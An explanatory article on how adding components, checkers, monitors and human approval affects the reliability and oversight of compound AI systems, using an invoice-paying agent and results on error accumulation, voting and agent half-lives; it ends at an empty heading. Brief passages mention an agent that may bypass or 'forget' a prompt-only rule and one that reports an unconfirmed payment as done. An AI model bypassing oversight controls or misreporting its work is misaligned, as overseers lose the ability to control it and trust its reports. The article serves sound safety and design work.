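# How adding components to an AI system affects its reliability and the oversight it needs

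## What are the components of an AI system, and what does each kind do for reliability?

A compound AI system does its task through several interacting components instead of one call to one model. A customer-service assistant, for example, may combine a language model with a search engine over the company's documents, a record of past conversations, a tool that issues refunds, and a second model that screens each reply before the customer sees it. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group. It describes such a system in terms of its language models, its other components, and the design that connects them. Retraining a model does not turn it into a compound system, even if it improves the model, because retraining does not connect the model to any new component.

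Engineers combine a language model with other parts because the model alone has gaps. Its training data ends at a fixed date, it sometimes produces fluent but false text, and it cannot move money or change a record by itself. Other parts can fill those gaps, but each can also fail, so someone has to test and monitor it. This raises the questions of how adding parts changes a compound system's failure rate and how it changes the work of oversight, meaning the testing, monitoring and human decisions that keep the system within bounds.

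### A system that pays invoices

An AI system that pays a company's suppliers might have three components that work in sequence. A reader extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the bank account and the purchase order number from a scanned invoice. A matcher looks up the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy, and compares it with the invoice. A payer instructs the bank to pay the invoices that match. Given correct input, each component produces correct output for 99 invoices in 100.

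In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) built an invoice reconciliation system from three agents, which are models that take actions through tools over several steps. One agent handles incoming documents and text recognition, another queries and updates the database, and the third coordinates the work and makes the final decision. Some companies divide the work much more finely. The catalogue in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) has at least eleven entries for invoice work, including agents that look for fraud, chase missing receipts and suggest tax codes.

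Where one component ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which set out definitions for the whole field, treats a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a system, down to the point where nobody can see or needs to see further inside. The reader in the example might contain a text-recognition program and a language model, but the company that buys it as a unit has one component. A workable rule is to count as a component any part that someone can add, remove or replace separately. Even for a single agent, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight core components: the model, its instructions, memory, planning, tools, communication protocols, controls,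 and logging.

### Four kinds of addition

Suppose the company starts buying abroad and adds a currency converter as a further link between the matcher and the payer. A foreign invoice is paid correctly only if the reader, the matcher, the converter and the payer all work. Engineers call this arrangement a series system, which works only if every component works. The converter lets the company pay foreign invoices, which it could not do before, but it also adds another place where a payment can go wrong. Because the reliabilities of the links multiply, a chain of good but imperfect parts is less reliable than any one of them.

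The company could also buy a second reader from another vendor and run it on the same scans. The second reader is a spare, and using several components for the same job so that the system keeps working if some fail is called redundancy. If one reader crashes, the system can use the other. Disagreement is harder to handle. When one reader returns $1,800 and the other $1,300, something has to choose between them, so designers often run three readers and take a vote. The vote counter is then a link, since every invoice passes through it.

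A checker judges another component's output or proposed action before it takes effect. In the example, a fraud checker might sit in front of the payer, compare the bank account on the invoice with the account on file, and block the payment if they differ. The checker makes no payments itself, so it cannot increase the number of correct ones, but it can turn some wrong payments into delays. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish two ways any detecting mechanism can fail. It can raise a false alarm, or it can stay silent when something has gone wrong. The fraud checker could therefore keep an honest supplier waiting for money or let the money go to a thief. Adding it lowers the rate of wrong payments but raises the rate of late ones, so whether the system becomes more reliable depends on how the company counts late payments.

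The veto also has to be enforced. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. The same applies to vetoes by automated checkers. Banking software that rejects any payment without a release code from the checker is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction telling the payer to leave flagged invoices alone.

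The last kind of addition is a tool or a permission that widens what the system can do. Suppose the company lets the payer edit the bank details it holds for suppliers, so that it can correct mistyped account numbers. Most invoices don't involve this permission, so the everyday failure rate may not change, but the worst case becomes more serious. Previously, a forged letter announcing a supplier's "new account" could at most misdirect the invoice it came with; now it can redirect every later payment to that supplier. IMDA calls the range of actions open to an agent its action-space, which depends on its tools and its permissions for those tools. It distinguishes this from autonomy, the degree to which the agent chooses its own steps. An agent with write access to the supplier database can corrupt it even if the agent follows a fixed procedure and chooses almost nothing for itself, whereas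 an agent with only read access cannot.

Tools also fail in ordinary ways. Huang and colleagues sort these failures into four kinds: the agent never properly calls the tool, the agent calls it with the wrong arguments, the tool returns an error, or the tool runs normally but returns something that makes the next step go wrong. Their system has three tools, so it has twelve categories of tool failure, not counting problems with the agents' judgment.

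Adding components therefore has no single effect on reliability. For example, two agents in the enterprise catalogue have identical descriptions, which say that they help identify the tax codes and ledger accounts for an invoice. If one takes over when the other is down, the company has a spare. If every invoice must pass through both, it has an extra link. If one reviews the other's choice and can reject it, it has a checker.

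A component can also play two roles at once. The fraud checker is a safeguard, but if the payer waits for its answer, it is also a link, and all payments stop when it goes down. If the payer goes ahead without an answer, payments continue unprotected, probably without anyone noticing. Designers have to choose which of these happens when the checker fails.

A component can also cause harm in ways unrelated to its purpose. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the near meltdown of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted.

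### Failures, alone and together

Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended task correctly under stated conditions. For the invoice system, it is the share of invoices for which the right supplier gets the right amount. The conditions matter because a reader that is right 99% of the time on typed domestic invoices may do far worse on handwritten ones, which the 99% figure doesn't cover.

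Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. For example, one invoice reader might misread a random invoice in every hundred, while another always misreads the layout one supplier uses. Running the same scan again will usually correct the first reader's error, but the second reader will repeat its mistake, so rerunning it provides no real backup.

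When several components fail, it matters whether the failures are independent or common-mode. Failures are independent if knowing that one component has failed does not change the probability that another has. For example, the reader misreads an amount under a coffee stain, and on another afternoon the payer's connection to the bank drops. A common-mode failure is the failure of several components on the same input or from the same cause. If a German supplier bills for 1.250 euros, meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty, and both readers treat the point as a decimal, both return one euro and twenty-five cents. Their agreement looks like confirmation, so a system that compares the two readers to catch errors misses this one.

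Other failures arise at an interface, the point where one component passes data, instructions or permissions to another. The reader might write a due date as 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the matcher might read it as 4 March, although each follows its own convention correctly. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a collection of test tasks for agents, tests for this kind of failure in an invoice-matching task. The first attempt to post an invoice returns the word "submitted", and only the ledger shows whether the posting went through. An agent that treats "submitted" as "done" will report a payment that may not exist.

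### When every part works and the outcome is still bad

Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm, and a system can be unsafe even when every component works as specified. Suppose a fraudster who has seen one of the company's purchase orders sends an invoice with the real supplier's letterhead and the correct order number and amount, but with a bank account the fraudster controls. The reader extracts every field accurately. The matcher confirms that the supplier, order number and amount agree with the purchase order, but its specification does not require it to check the bank account. The payer then sends the money to the account on the invoice, as designed.

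An agent can mishandle an invoice even when no one is committing fraud. *TRACE* (2026) includes a worked case in which an agent processes a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The firm is an approved, low-risk vendor, and the amount matches the purchase order. The agent's written procedure treats invoices under $50,000 as routine, but company policy now requires the procurement department to review anything above $25,000, and nobody updated the procedure. The database also has a flag showing that this vendor requires review, but the procedure doesn't include a step to check it. The invoice therefore passes the vendor and purchase order checks but skips the required review.

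Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on the safety of software-controlled systems for some forty years, generalises the point in a column for Communications of the ACM. She argues that accidents can happen even when every component works reliably, usually because the components interact unsafely, so safety has to be assessed for the whole system in its setting. Her example is the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

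One could reasonably object that if the system's real task is to pay what the company owes, then paying a fraudster is simply unreliable, and no separate word is needed. Avižienis and colleagues lean this way. They judge failure against what the system is for, and when a service meets its written specification but is still unacceptable, they attribute the fault to the specification. By that standard, the invoice system failed even though every component followed its instructions.

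That handles the fraud, but I doubt it handles everything.

Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM describes a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very reliably while polluting the land around it. The invoice system could likewise pay every genuine bill on time but leave suppliers' bank details in a log that anyone in the building can open. Conversely, a payer that refuses every invoice would prevent fraud but be useless. A company could rewrite the task to exclude each harm it wants to avoid, but those exclusions would be safety requirements.

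Definitions differ on whether reliability includes safety. Rabanser and colleagues count safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability. But they leave it out of their overall reliability score, because a rare catastrophe would barely change an average over many harmless runs. Using "safety" and "reliability" as separate terms also helps keep rare catastrophes from being overlooked.

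### Testing, monitoring and the power to stop

Oversight of such a system takes three forms, which catch different problems. The first is testing before use, in which the company runs the system on invoices whose correct treatment it already knows, including some forgeries. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes the task accurately, whether it keeps to policy, and how it uses its tools. A test's findings depend on what its author thought to require. The matcher will pass a test against its specification because the specification doesn't mention bank accounts. Only a test of the whole chain with a forged invoice exposes the gap.

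A monitor is a component or person that watches the system while it is in use and raises alerts, for instance when payments to newly registered accounts double within a day. It can detect kinds of fraud that no tester anticipated. Unlike a checker, a monitor does not necessarily hold payments until it has examined them, so some of the money may be gone by the time it raises an alert. IMDA notes that agents act so fast that it is hard for oversight mechanisms to stop unauthorised actions before they do harm.

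Another kind of component is a human decision to approve or stop what the system does. An accounts manager might sign off every payment above $10,000 and have the authority to shut the payer down. IMDA describes a range of arrangements, in which a person approves every action, approves only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or only audits the record afterwards. Monitoring protects nothing unless someone has the authority to act on its alerts.

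A person who approves payments acts as another checker and can fail in the same two ways, by blocking good payments or approving bad ones. IMDA is particularly concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without real scrutiny, and about fatigue from constant alerts. It also concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. The fraud checker itself adds to the work people have to do. Before the company switches it on, someone has to test it on both forged and genuine invoices. Afterwards, someone has to track its false alarms, and a clerk has to decide what to do with each invoice it blocks.

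## How quickly do errors build up when every part must work?

The reader, the matcher and the payer in the invoice system are each 99% reliable. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. Engineers call this multiplication Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb during the Second World War and on American missiles afterwards. For a series system of n parts with reliabilities r₁ to rₙ, the reliability of the whole is

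R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

and if all the parts are equally reliable, R = rⁿ. Two parts with reliabilities of 95% and 80%, for example, make a system that works only 76% of the time.

Turned round, the formula gives the reliability that each part needs if the whole is to reach a target: r = R^(1/n).

| Parts in the chain | Reliability of the chain if each part is 99% reliable | Reliability each part needs for a 99% reliable chain |
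|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 99.67% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.99% |

When errors are rare, a chain's chance of failure is roughly the sum of its parts' chances of failure. If a 100-part chain may fail only once in 100 uses, each part may fail only about once in 10,000. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that slightly better accuracy on single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. A chain with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising that accuracy to 99.9% extends the length to about 690.

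Multiplying the reliabilities of the parts is always valid if each figure is the probability that a part works given that all the earlier parts have worked. If the parts fail independently, an engineer can instead use figures measured on each part alone. Doing this with AI components is risky, since a model may behave differently inside a long job than it did in its own short test.

### Limits that hold without independence

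A series system fails at least as often as its least reliable part, and at most as often as the sum of its parts' error rates. These limits hold no matter how the parts' failures are related.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for answers assembled from pieces. They wanted to train models on problems the models couldn't solve directly, so they had each model solve simpler pieces and then joined the results. In one task, the model found a route through each room of a grid, and a program linked the routes into a path through all the rooms. The floor requires a "no-masking" assumption, meaning that any wrong piece makes the joined answer wrong. Their example has ten components, each 90% accurate. If all ten err on the same tenth of the problems, the joined answers are still 90% accurate. If each errs on a different tenth, every joined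 answer is wrong. If the errors are independent, 35% of the joined answers are correct.

For short chains of good parts, the limits are much tighter. A chain of three parts, each 99% reliable, fails between 1% and 3% of the time, and Lusser's law gives 2.97%. Independence is then nearly the worst case, so an engineer who assumes it will rarely be too optimistic, provided the parts are still 99% reliable inside the system. For 100 such parts, the limits are 1% and 100%, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

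The law also predicts errors well in the grid task. Shin and colleagues started with seven models of differing skill. One of them got 21.4% of single rooms wrong, so the law predicts errors in 38.2% of two-room routes, and the measured figure was 38.1%. For all seven models, the prediction is within half a percentage point of the measured figure.

Both the law and the ceiling are based on the assumption that correct parts make a correct whole. In another of the tasks, a program added long numbers by splitting them into blocks, adding each block and writing the results side by side. To add 1160 and 2245, it calculated 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then wrote 33105 instead of carrying the 1 to get 3405. In the first round of training, 61% of the joined sums were wrong, nearly all because of missed carries like this, which better addition within the blocks would not have fixed.

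Lusser's law relates a chain's reliability to that of its links, but a designer often has to choose between a chain and a single model that does the whole job. Shin and colleagues also compared these two options, using questions that take several look-ups to answer. Their largest model, trained only on single look-ups, answered 43% of two-step questions correctly in one go and 63% when it received the sub-questions one at a time. Splitting a job makes each step easier but adds steps. On four-step questions, where four answers in a row had to be right, the gain was much smaller, from 38% to 44%.

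### Why the build-up can be slower

Some errors do no harm because nothing later depends on them. If the reader misspells a supplier's name but the matcher looks up the supplier by order number, the right company still gets paid. In the tasks with grids, text strings and computer code, at most 1.6% of the joined answers were right despite a wrong piece. On four-step questions, the share was 31% to 37%. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, which accepted several wordings for the final answer but only one for each intermediate step. How often errors are harmless depends heavily on the task, and a designer can't count on it where every digit matters.

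Detecting errors and retrying can raise reliability much more. A chain of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable succeeds about 37% of the time. If a check after every step catches nine in ten errors, never rejects a correct result, and sends failed steps back for another attempt, a wrong result gets through a step about once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100, and the chain's reliability rises to about 90%. This assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which is not true of the reader that always misreads one supplier's layout.

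*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) argues against pessimism about long chains, using a run in which a model works through MD5, a standard procedure that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. The run takes 196 tool calls, each of which depends on earlier ones. If each call had a 99% chance of being correct, a run of that length would succeed 14% of the time. A 50% chance of success would require about 99.65% per call. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers repeat each basic operation and take the most common answer.

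Errors may also concentrate in a few decisive steps. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this case for tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one after another. They are replying to a well-known argument that a model with a 1% error rate per token gets a 100-token text right only 37% of the time, and has no hope with a long one. In their account most tokens are nearly safe, because grammar and the preceding text all but determine them. The risk lies in a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators. If a text of n tokens has k key ones, the chance that it is correct is roughly

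(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest. If k stops growing at some length and e_non falls towards zero, longer texts carry almost no extra risk.

How fast reliability falls then depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the length of the text, and there is little evidence on this. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. But if 9% of tokens were key at every length, reliability would still fall exponentially, only more slowly. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the others, a text of 1,000 tokens would be right about 40% of the time and a text of 10,000 almost never. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly than the text, and describe their work as a synthesis of other people's results, with no fitted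 curves.

The same idea applies to chains of components, but concentrating the errors does not by itself reduce them. A chain with nine perfect components and one that is 90% reliable fails 10% of the time, while a chain of ten components that are each 99% reliable fails 9.6% of the time. The benefit comes when the chain gets longer. Adding a program that reformats dates to the invoice system, for example, adds hardly any risk, so the number of components alone is a poor guide to how often the system will fail.

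### Do agents have a half-life?

An agent's steps on a long task form a chain. The best-known data on such chains come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed people on the same tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the results, which is that the agent runs the same risk of failing for every minute that a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant-hazard model, where the hazard is the risk of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. The model applies Lusser's law by treating each minute of human time as a component.

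Under the rule, success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long. The tasks an agent can do 90% of the time are about a seventh as long as those it can do half the time, and those it can do 99% of the time are about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a half-life of 59 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of up to 15 minutes, compared with the 19 minutes predicted by the rule. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better than the rule on long tasks. They succeeded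 about 50% of the time at an hour and a half, which would imply 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall during a task. A shape parameter of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls. The estimates were below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On these estimates, an agent that has got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

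The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, a constant hazard implies 99% reliability on tasks of about 52 seconds, whereas a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 implies about three seconds. METR's S-shaped curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts 99% reliability at tasks about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that task lengths at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain". *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats length as a measure of difficulty, like an opponent's chess rating, so a long task need not be a chain of many short ones. This reading reportedly fits about as well as the constant hazard.

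Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of this kind are not enough to determine whether the hazard falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of one kind of task and a 5% chance in each hour of another, and a test contains equal numbers of both. The agent succeeds on 72.5% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard for all tasks would predict 28% success on four-hour tasks, but the actual rate is 44%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier kind. The combined curve appears to show a falling hazard, although the hazard is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that a Weibull shape parameter below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises within each task.

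Zhao also tested whether steps keep their error rate when the job around them grows. An open model, Qwen3-8B, carried out a chain of small multiplications and additions, each using the previous result. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one, so the figure measured on the short job was too optimistic for the long one. A second model showed a larger drop on chains twice as long. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Both models are fairly small, and the task was artificial and involved no tools, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how commercial agents would perform.

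*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models make more mistakes when the text they are working from contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models are no less prone to this, but letting a model reason before it answers reduces the effect. These errors build up faster than Lusser's law predicts from the accuracy of the first few steps.

Restarting a long task partway through can reduce errors. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, beginning from the correct value at step 24, the error rate dropped back to about the level of the short version. In practice, a person or some other checker has to verify that the intermediate value is correct.

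### Errors that spread from stage to stage

In a compound system, one component's mistakes become another's input. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated self-driving car. Two components detect objects, one from camera images and one from laser scans, and a third combines their results to work out where each object is. To imitate bad weather, the researchers injected errors into both detectors at rates taken from earlier studies of real conditions, such as 55% for the camera detector and 50% for the laser detector in rain. The bad weather lasted the full 200 seconds in some scenarios, and only from seconds 50 to 100 and 150 to 200 in others. The researchers ran each scenario thirty times.

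Their statistical model separates the errors the third component makes on its own, at a constant rate, from those triggered by a recent detector error, whose effect fades with time. They fitted this model and three standard reliability models that ignore the detectors to the first 180 seconds, then used each to predict the number of errors in the last 20. In constant weather all four predicted about equally well, because errors inherited at a steady rate look just like a steady error rate. When the bad weather came and went, the three standard models did clearly worse.

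Pan and colleagues warn that ignoring such spreading can make engineers underestimate the risk of system failure. Their experiment measured how far off the predictions were, but not whether they were too high or too low. Underestimates are likely in the intermittent scenarios, though, because a model that averages over periods with few errors and periods with many will predict too few for a final 20 seconds in which errors are frequent throughout.

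Ignoring dependence can also lead engineers to blame the wrong component. In a separate test on artificial data, the downstream component made 0.5 errors of its own per unit of time, and each upstream error set off another 0.3 on average. From the whole record, the researchers estimated these figures at 0.48 and just under 0.3. When they cut the record into 500 short windows and ignored any spreading between windows, the first estimate rose to 0.53 and the second fell to 0.25. An engineer relying on the second pair of estimates would put too much work into the downstream component and too little into the upstream ones.

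## Can a reliable system be built from unreliable parts?

A chain loses reliability with every link, but a designer can also add parts that repeat a job the system already does. Suppose the company runs three invoice readers on every scan, and a program accepts any amount that at least two of them report. If each reader errs with probability p and their failures are independent, the chance that two or more err on the same invoice is

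3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The first term covers the three possible pairs of wrong readers, and the second covers all three being wrong. For p = 1%, the result is about 0.03%, or one invoice in 3,400. This slightly overstates the risk, because if two readers misread an amount differently, there is no majority and the program can send the invoice to a clerk.

Voting makes a large difference to long chains. In a chain of 100 parts that are each 99% reliable, tripling every part and taking a vote after each step raises the reliability of the whole from 37% to 97%, so the chain fails about a twentieth as often. This assumes that the vote counters never fail.

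Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, note that when agents judge the same question independently and do better than chance, the error of a majority vote falls exponentially as agents are added. If each agent errs 10% of the time, a majority vote of three errs 2.8% of the time, of five 0.9%, and of seven 0.3%. All these figures assume that the agents err independently, which AI components often don't.

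Voting increases the error rate when each part is wrong more than half the time. Three parts that each err 60% of the time produce a vote that errs 65% of the time. Voting also works badly when the parts differ greatly in quality. If one reader errs 0.1% of the time, another 10% and a third 40%, the two weak readers wrongly outvote the good one on about 4% of invoices, and the company would do better to use the good reader alone.

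In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the hazard codes for nine substances, about ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that companies can run themselves, made 30. A program then kept every code that a majority of the models reported. This vote corrected 36 of the 37 mistakes, so it did far better than the two weaker models but no better than GPT-5-mini. Nine substances are too few to show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable in general, but the vote still gives some protection to a designer who doesn't know in advance which model is best.

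The one mistake that got through came from the voting procedure. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so a code counted only if both remaining models reported it, and one of them left a code out.

### Von Neumann's noisy gates

The vote counter, the program that compares the three invoice readers' answers, can also fail. If it errs 1% of the time, as each reader does, the whole system errs about 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than one reader alone. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that adding agents cannot bring the failure rate below the counter's own. In their case, a counter that failed 5% of the time would cancel most of the vote's advantage over Gemini.

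The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked what a designer can do when every part is fallible, including the ones that count votes. His basic part was a majority gate, which takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value that appears at least twice. Each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others. If the inputs are three independent copies of the same signal, each wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

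η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the voting formula from the invoice readers. The gate's own errors add ε, and the factor (1 − 2ε) accounts for gate errors that reverse a wrong vote. Even with perfect inputs, the output is wrong with probability ε, so a system that ends in a single gate can never be more reliable than that gate. Voting can still stop errors from building up before the final gate.

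Whether voting reduces the error depends on ε, the rate at which gates err. Suppose gates err 8% of the time and the incoming signals are wrong 30% of the time. Voting reduces the error to 26% after one round and 22% after two, and with further rounds it settles at a little over 10%. If gates err 20% of the time, an initial error of only 10% rises to 22% after one round, 27% after two and 31% after three, and eventually reaches 50%, no better than a coin toss.

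The threshold is ε = 1/6. If a signal is right with probability ½ + d, for some small d, a perfect three-way vote raises this to about ½ + 1.5d. The gate's noise then multiplies the margin over ½ by (1 − 2ε). The margin grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, so ε must be below 1/6.

Von Neumann showed that his own method fails above this threshold. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) reports that Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that no other arrangement of three-input gates can tolerate more errors, at least in circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Evans and Schulman found the exact limit for every larger odd number of inputs. The limit is about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven, and it approaches 50% as the number grows, so a vote among more inputs can tolerate less reliable parts.

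A useful circuit has to compute as well as vote. When a gate combines different signals instead of copies of one signal, errors add up as they do in any chain. Von Neumann therefore alternated layers that compute with layers that vote, and his proof for this design holds only if gates err less than 0.73% of the time. Each extra layer also roughly triples the number of gates, so a circuit ten layers deep would need about 59,000 gates, and one twenty layers deep about 3.5 billion. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

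His second method, multiplexing, carries each signal on a bundle of lines. A bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its lines are on and as a 0 if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. Gates combine two bundles line by line, and a restoring stage then shuffles the lines and recombines them so that fewer disagree with the majority. One bad gate can spoil only a line or two, so a malfunction requires many errors at once.

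Von Neumann put the chance of a malfunction per operation, for gates that err 0.5% of the time, at 2.7% with bundles of 1,000 lines, four in a million with 5,000, and less than two in ten billion with 10,000. In his example, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. With 17,500 lines, a quarter more, it would be 1,600 times as reliable.

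At these sizes, adding about 1,100 lines to each bundle makes a malfunction ten times rarer. A circuit with ten times as many gates has ten times as many chances to malfunction, so it needs about 1,100 more lines per bundle to be equally safe. Bundle size therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of gates. *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays* (Gacs, 1989) gives the general result that a circuit with a constant times N log N noisy parts can do the work of N perfect ones.

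Gacs also explains why the logarithm seems unavoidable. A million coin tosses will probably include a run of at least 18 heads, and in the same way a large computation will include a group of roughly log N parts that all fail by chance. Each important piece of information must therefore be spread over more parts than that.

Both results assume that faults are independent and transient, so that a part that errs once works normally the next time. The invoice reader that always misreads one supplier's layout has a permanent fault, and three copies of it would all misread that layout, so taking a vote among them would not correct the error.

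The copies must also do the same job. In many agent systems, a lead agent divides a task among helpers that each do a different piece. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that this division provides no redundancy, because the result is right only if every piece is.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to language models. Their system, MAKER, splits a task into single steps and gives each to a separate agent, which receives only its instructions and the current state of the task. The agent returns an action and the new state, which a program passes to the next agent. For every step, MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because they suggest that the model's reasoning has gone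 wrong.

The chance of finishing the whole task without an error is

p_full = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

where s is the number of steps in the task, m is the number of steps each agent handles, p is the probability that an agent gets a single step right, and k is the lead an answer needs to win. The formula comes from a classic problem called the gambler's ruin. If the right answer gets each vote with probability p and a single wrong answer gets it otherwise, the right answer is the first to lead by k with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k), which equals 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The task requires s/m such votes to go the right way, so the formula raises this probability to the power s/m, as in Lusser's law.

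For a model that gets 99% of steps right on a million-step task, with one step per agent, (1 − p)/p is 1/99, and the results are as follows.

| Lead needed to win (k) | Chance that a vote picks the wrong answer | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead, k, makes a wrong result 99 times rarer, so k has to rise by one only when the task becomes 99 times as long. The lead therefore grows as ln s, the natural logarithm of the number of steps. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) model calls on average, which is 4.1 for a lead of four. The total number of calls is this average times the number of steps, so it grows as s ln s. A million-step task would take about 4.1 million calls. A task 99 times as long would need a lead of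 five and about 505 million calls, or 124 times as many.

Giving each agent more steps (a larger m) leaves fewer votes to win, which raises p_full in the formula, but it also raises the cost. An agent must get all m steps right to vote for the right answer, and long wrong answers rarely match each other, so it takes many more answers for one to build up a lead. The cost per step rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). With p = 0.99 and the same k, ten steps per agent cost about 9% more than single steps, 100 steps cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000 steps cost nearly 23,000 times as much. Small batches are therefore affordable, but giving a single agent the whole task is far too expensive under this scheme.

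Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models tested earlier in 2025 could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, but almost always failed with more. To choose a model for MAKER, the researchers measured several models' error rates on sample steps and estimated the cost of a full run with each. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have cost less, but its hosting service was less reliable than OpenAI's. They aimed for a 95% chance of success and calculated that k = 3 would be enough. By the formula, this requires a model that errs on fewer than about one step in 270.

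MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Nearly every step needed only a few votes, but step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The right move was to shift disk 2. In the wrong answers, the model read one stack upside down, so it mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers gave the same move but described the resulting position in two different ways. Answers counted as votes for the same candidate only if both the move and the position matched, so the votes for the mistake were split between two candidates.

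Discarding suspect answers seems to have helped most on steps like this. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so they hardly affected the average error rate, but repeated mistakes on the same step tended to come with signs of confusion. If errors had been spread randomly across steps, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the entire run. When the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them, both votes were wrong on many more steps than that.

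### How far the result reaches

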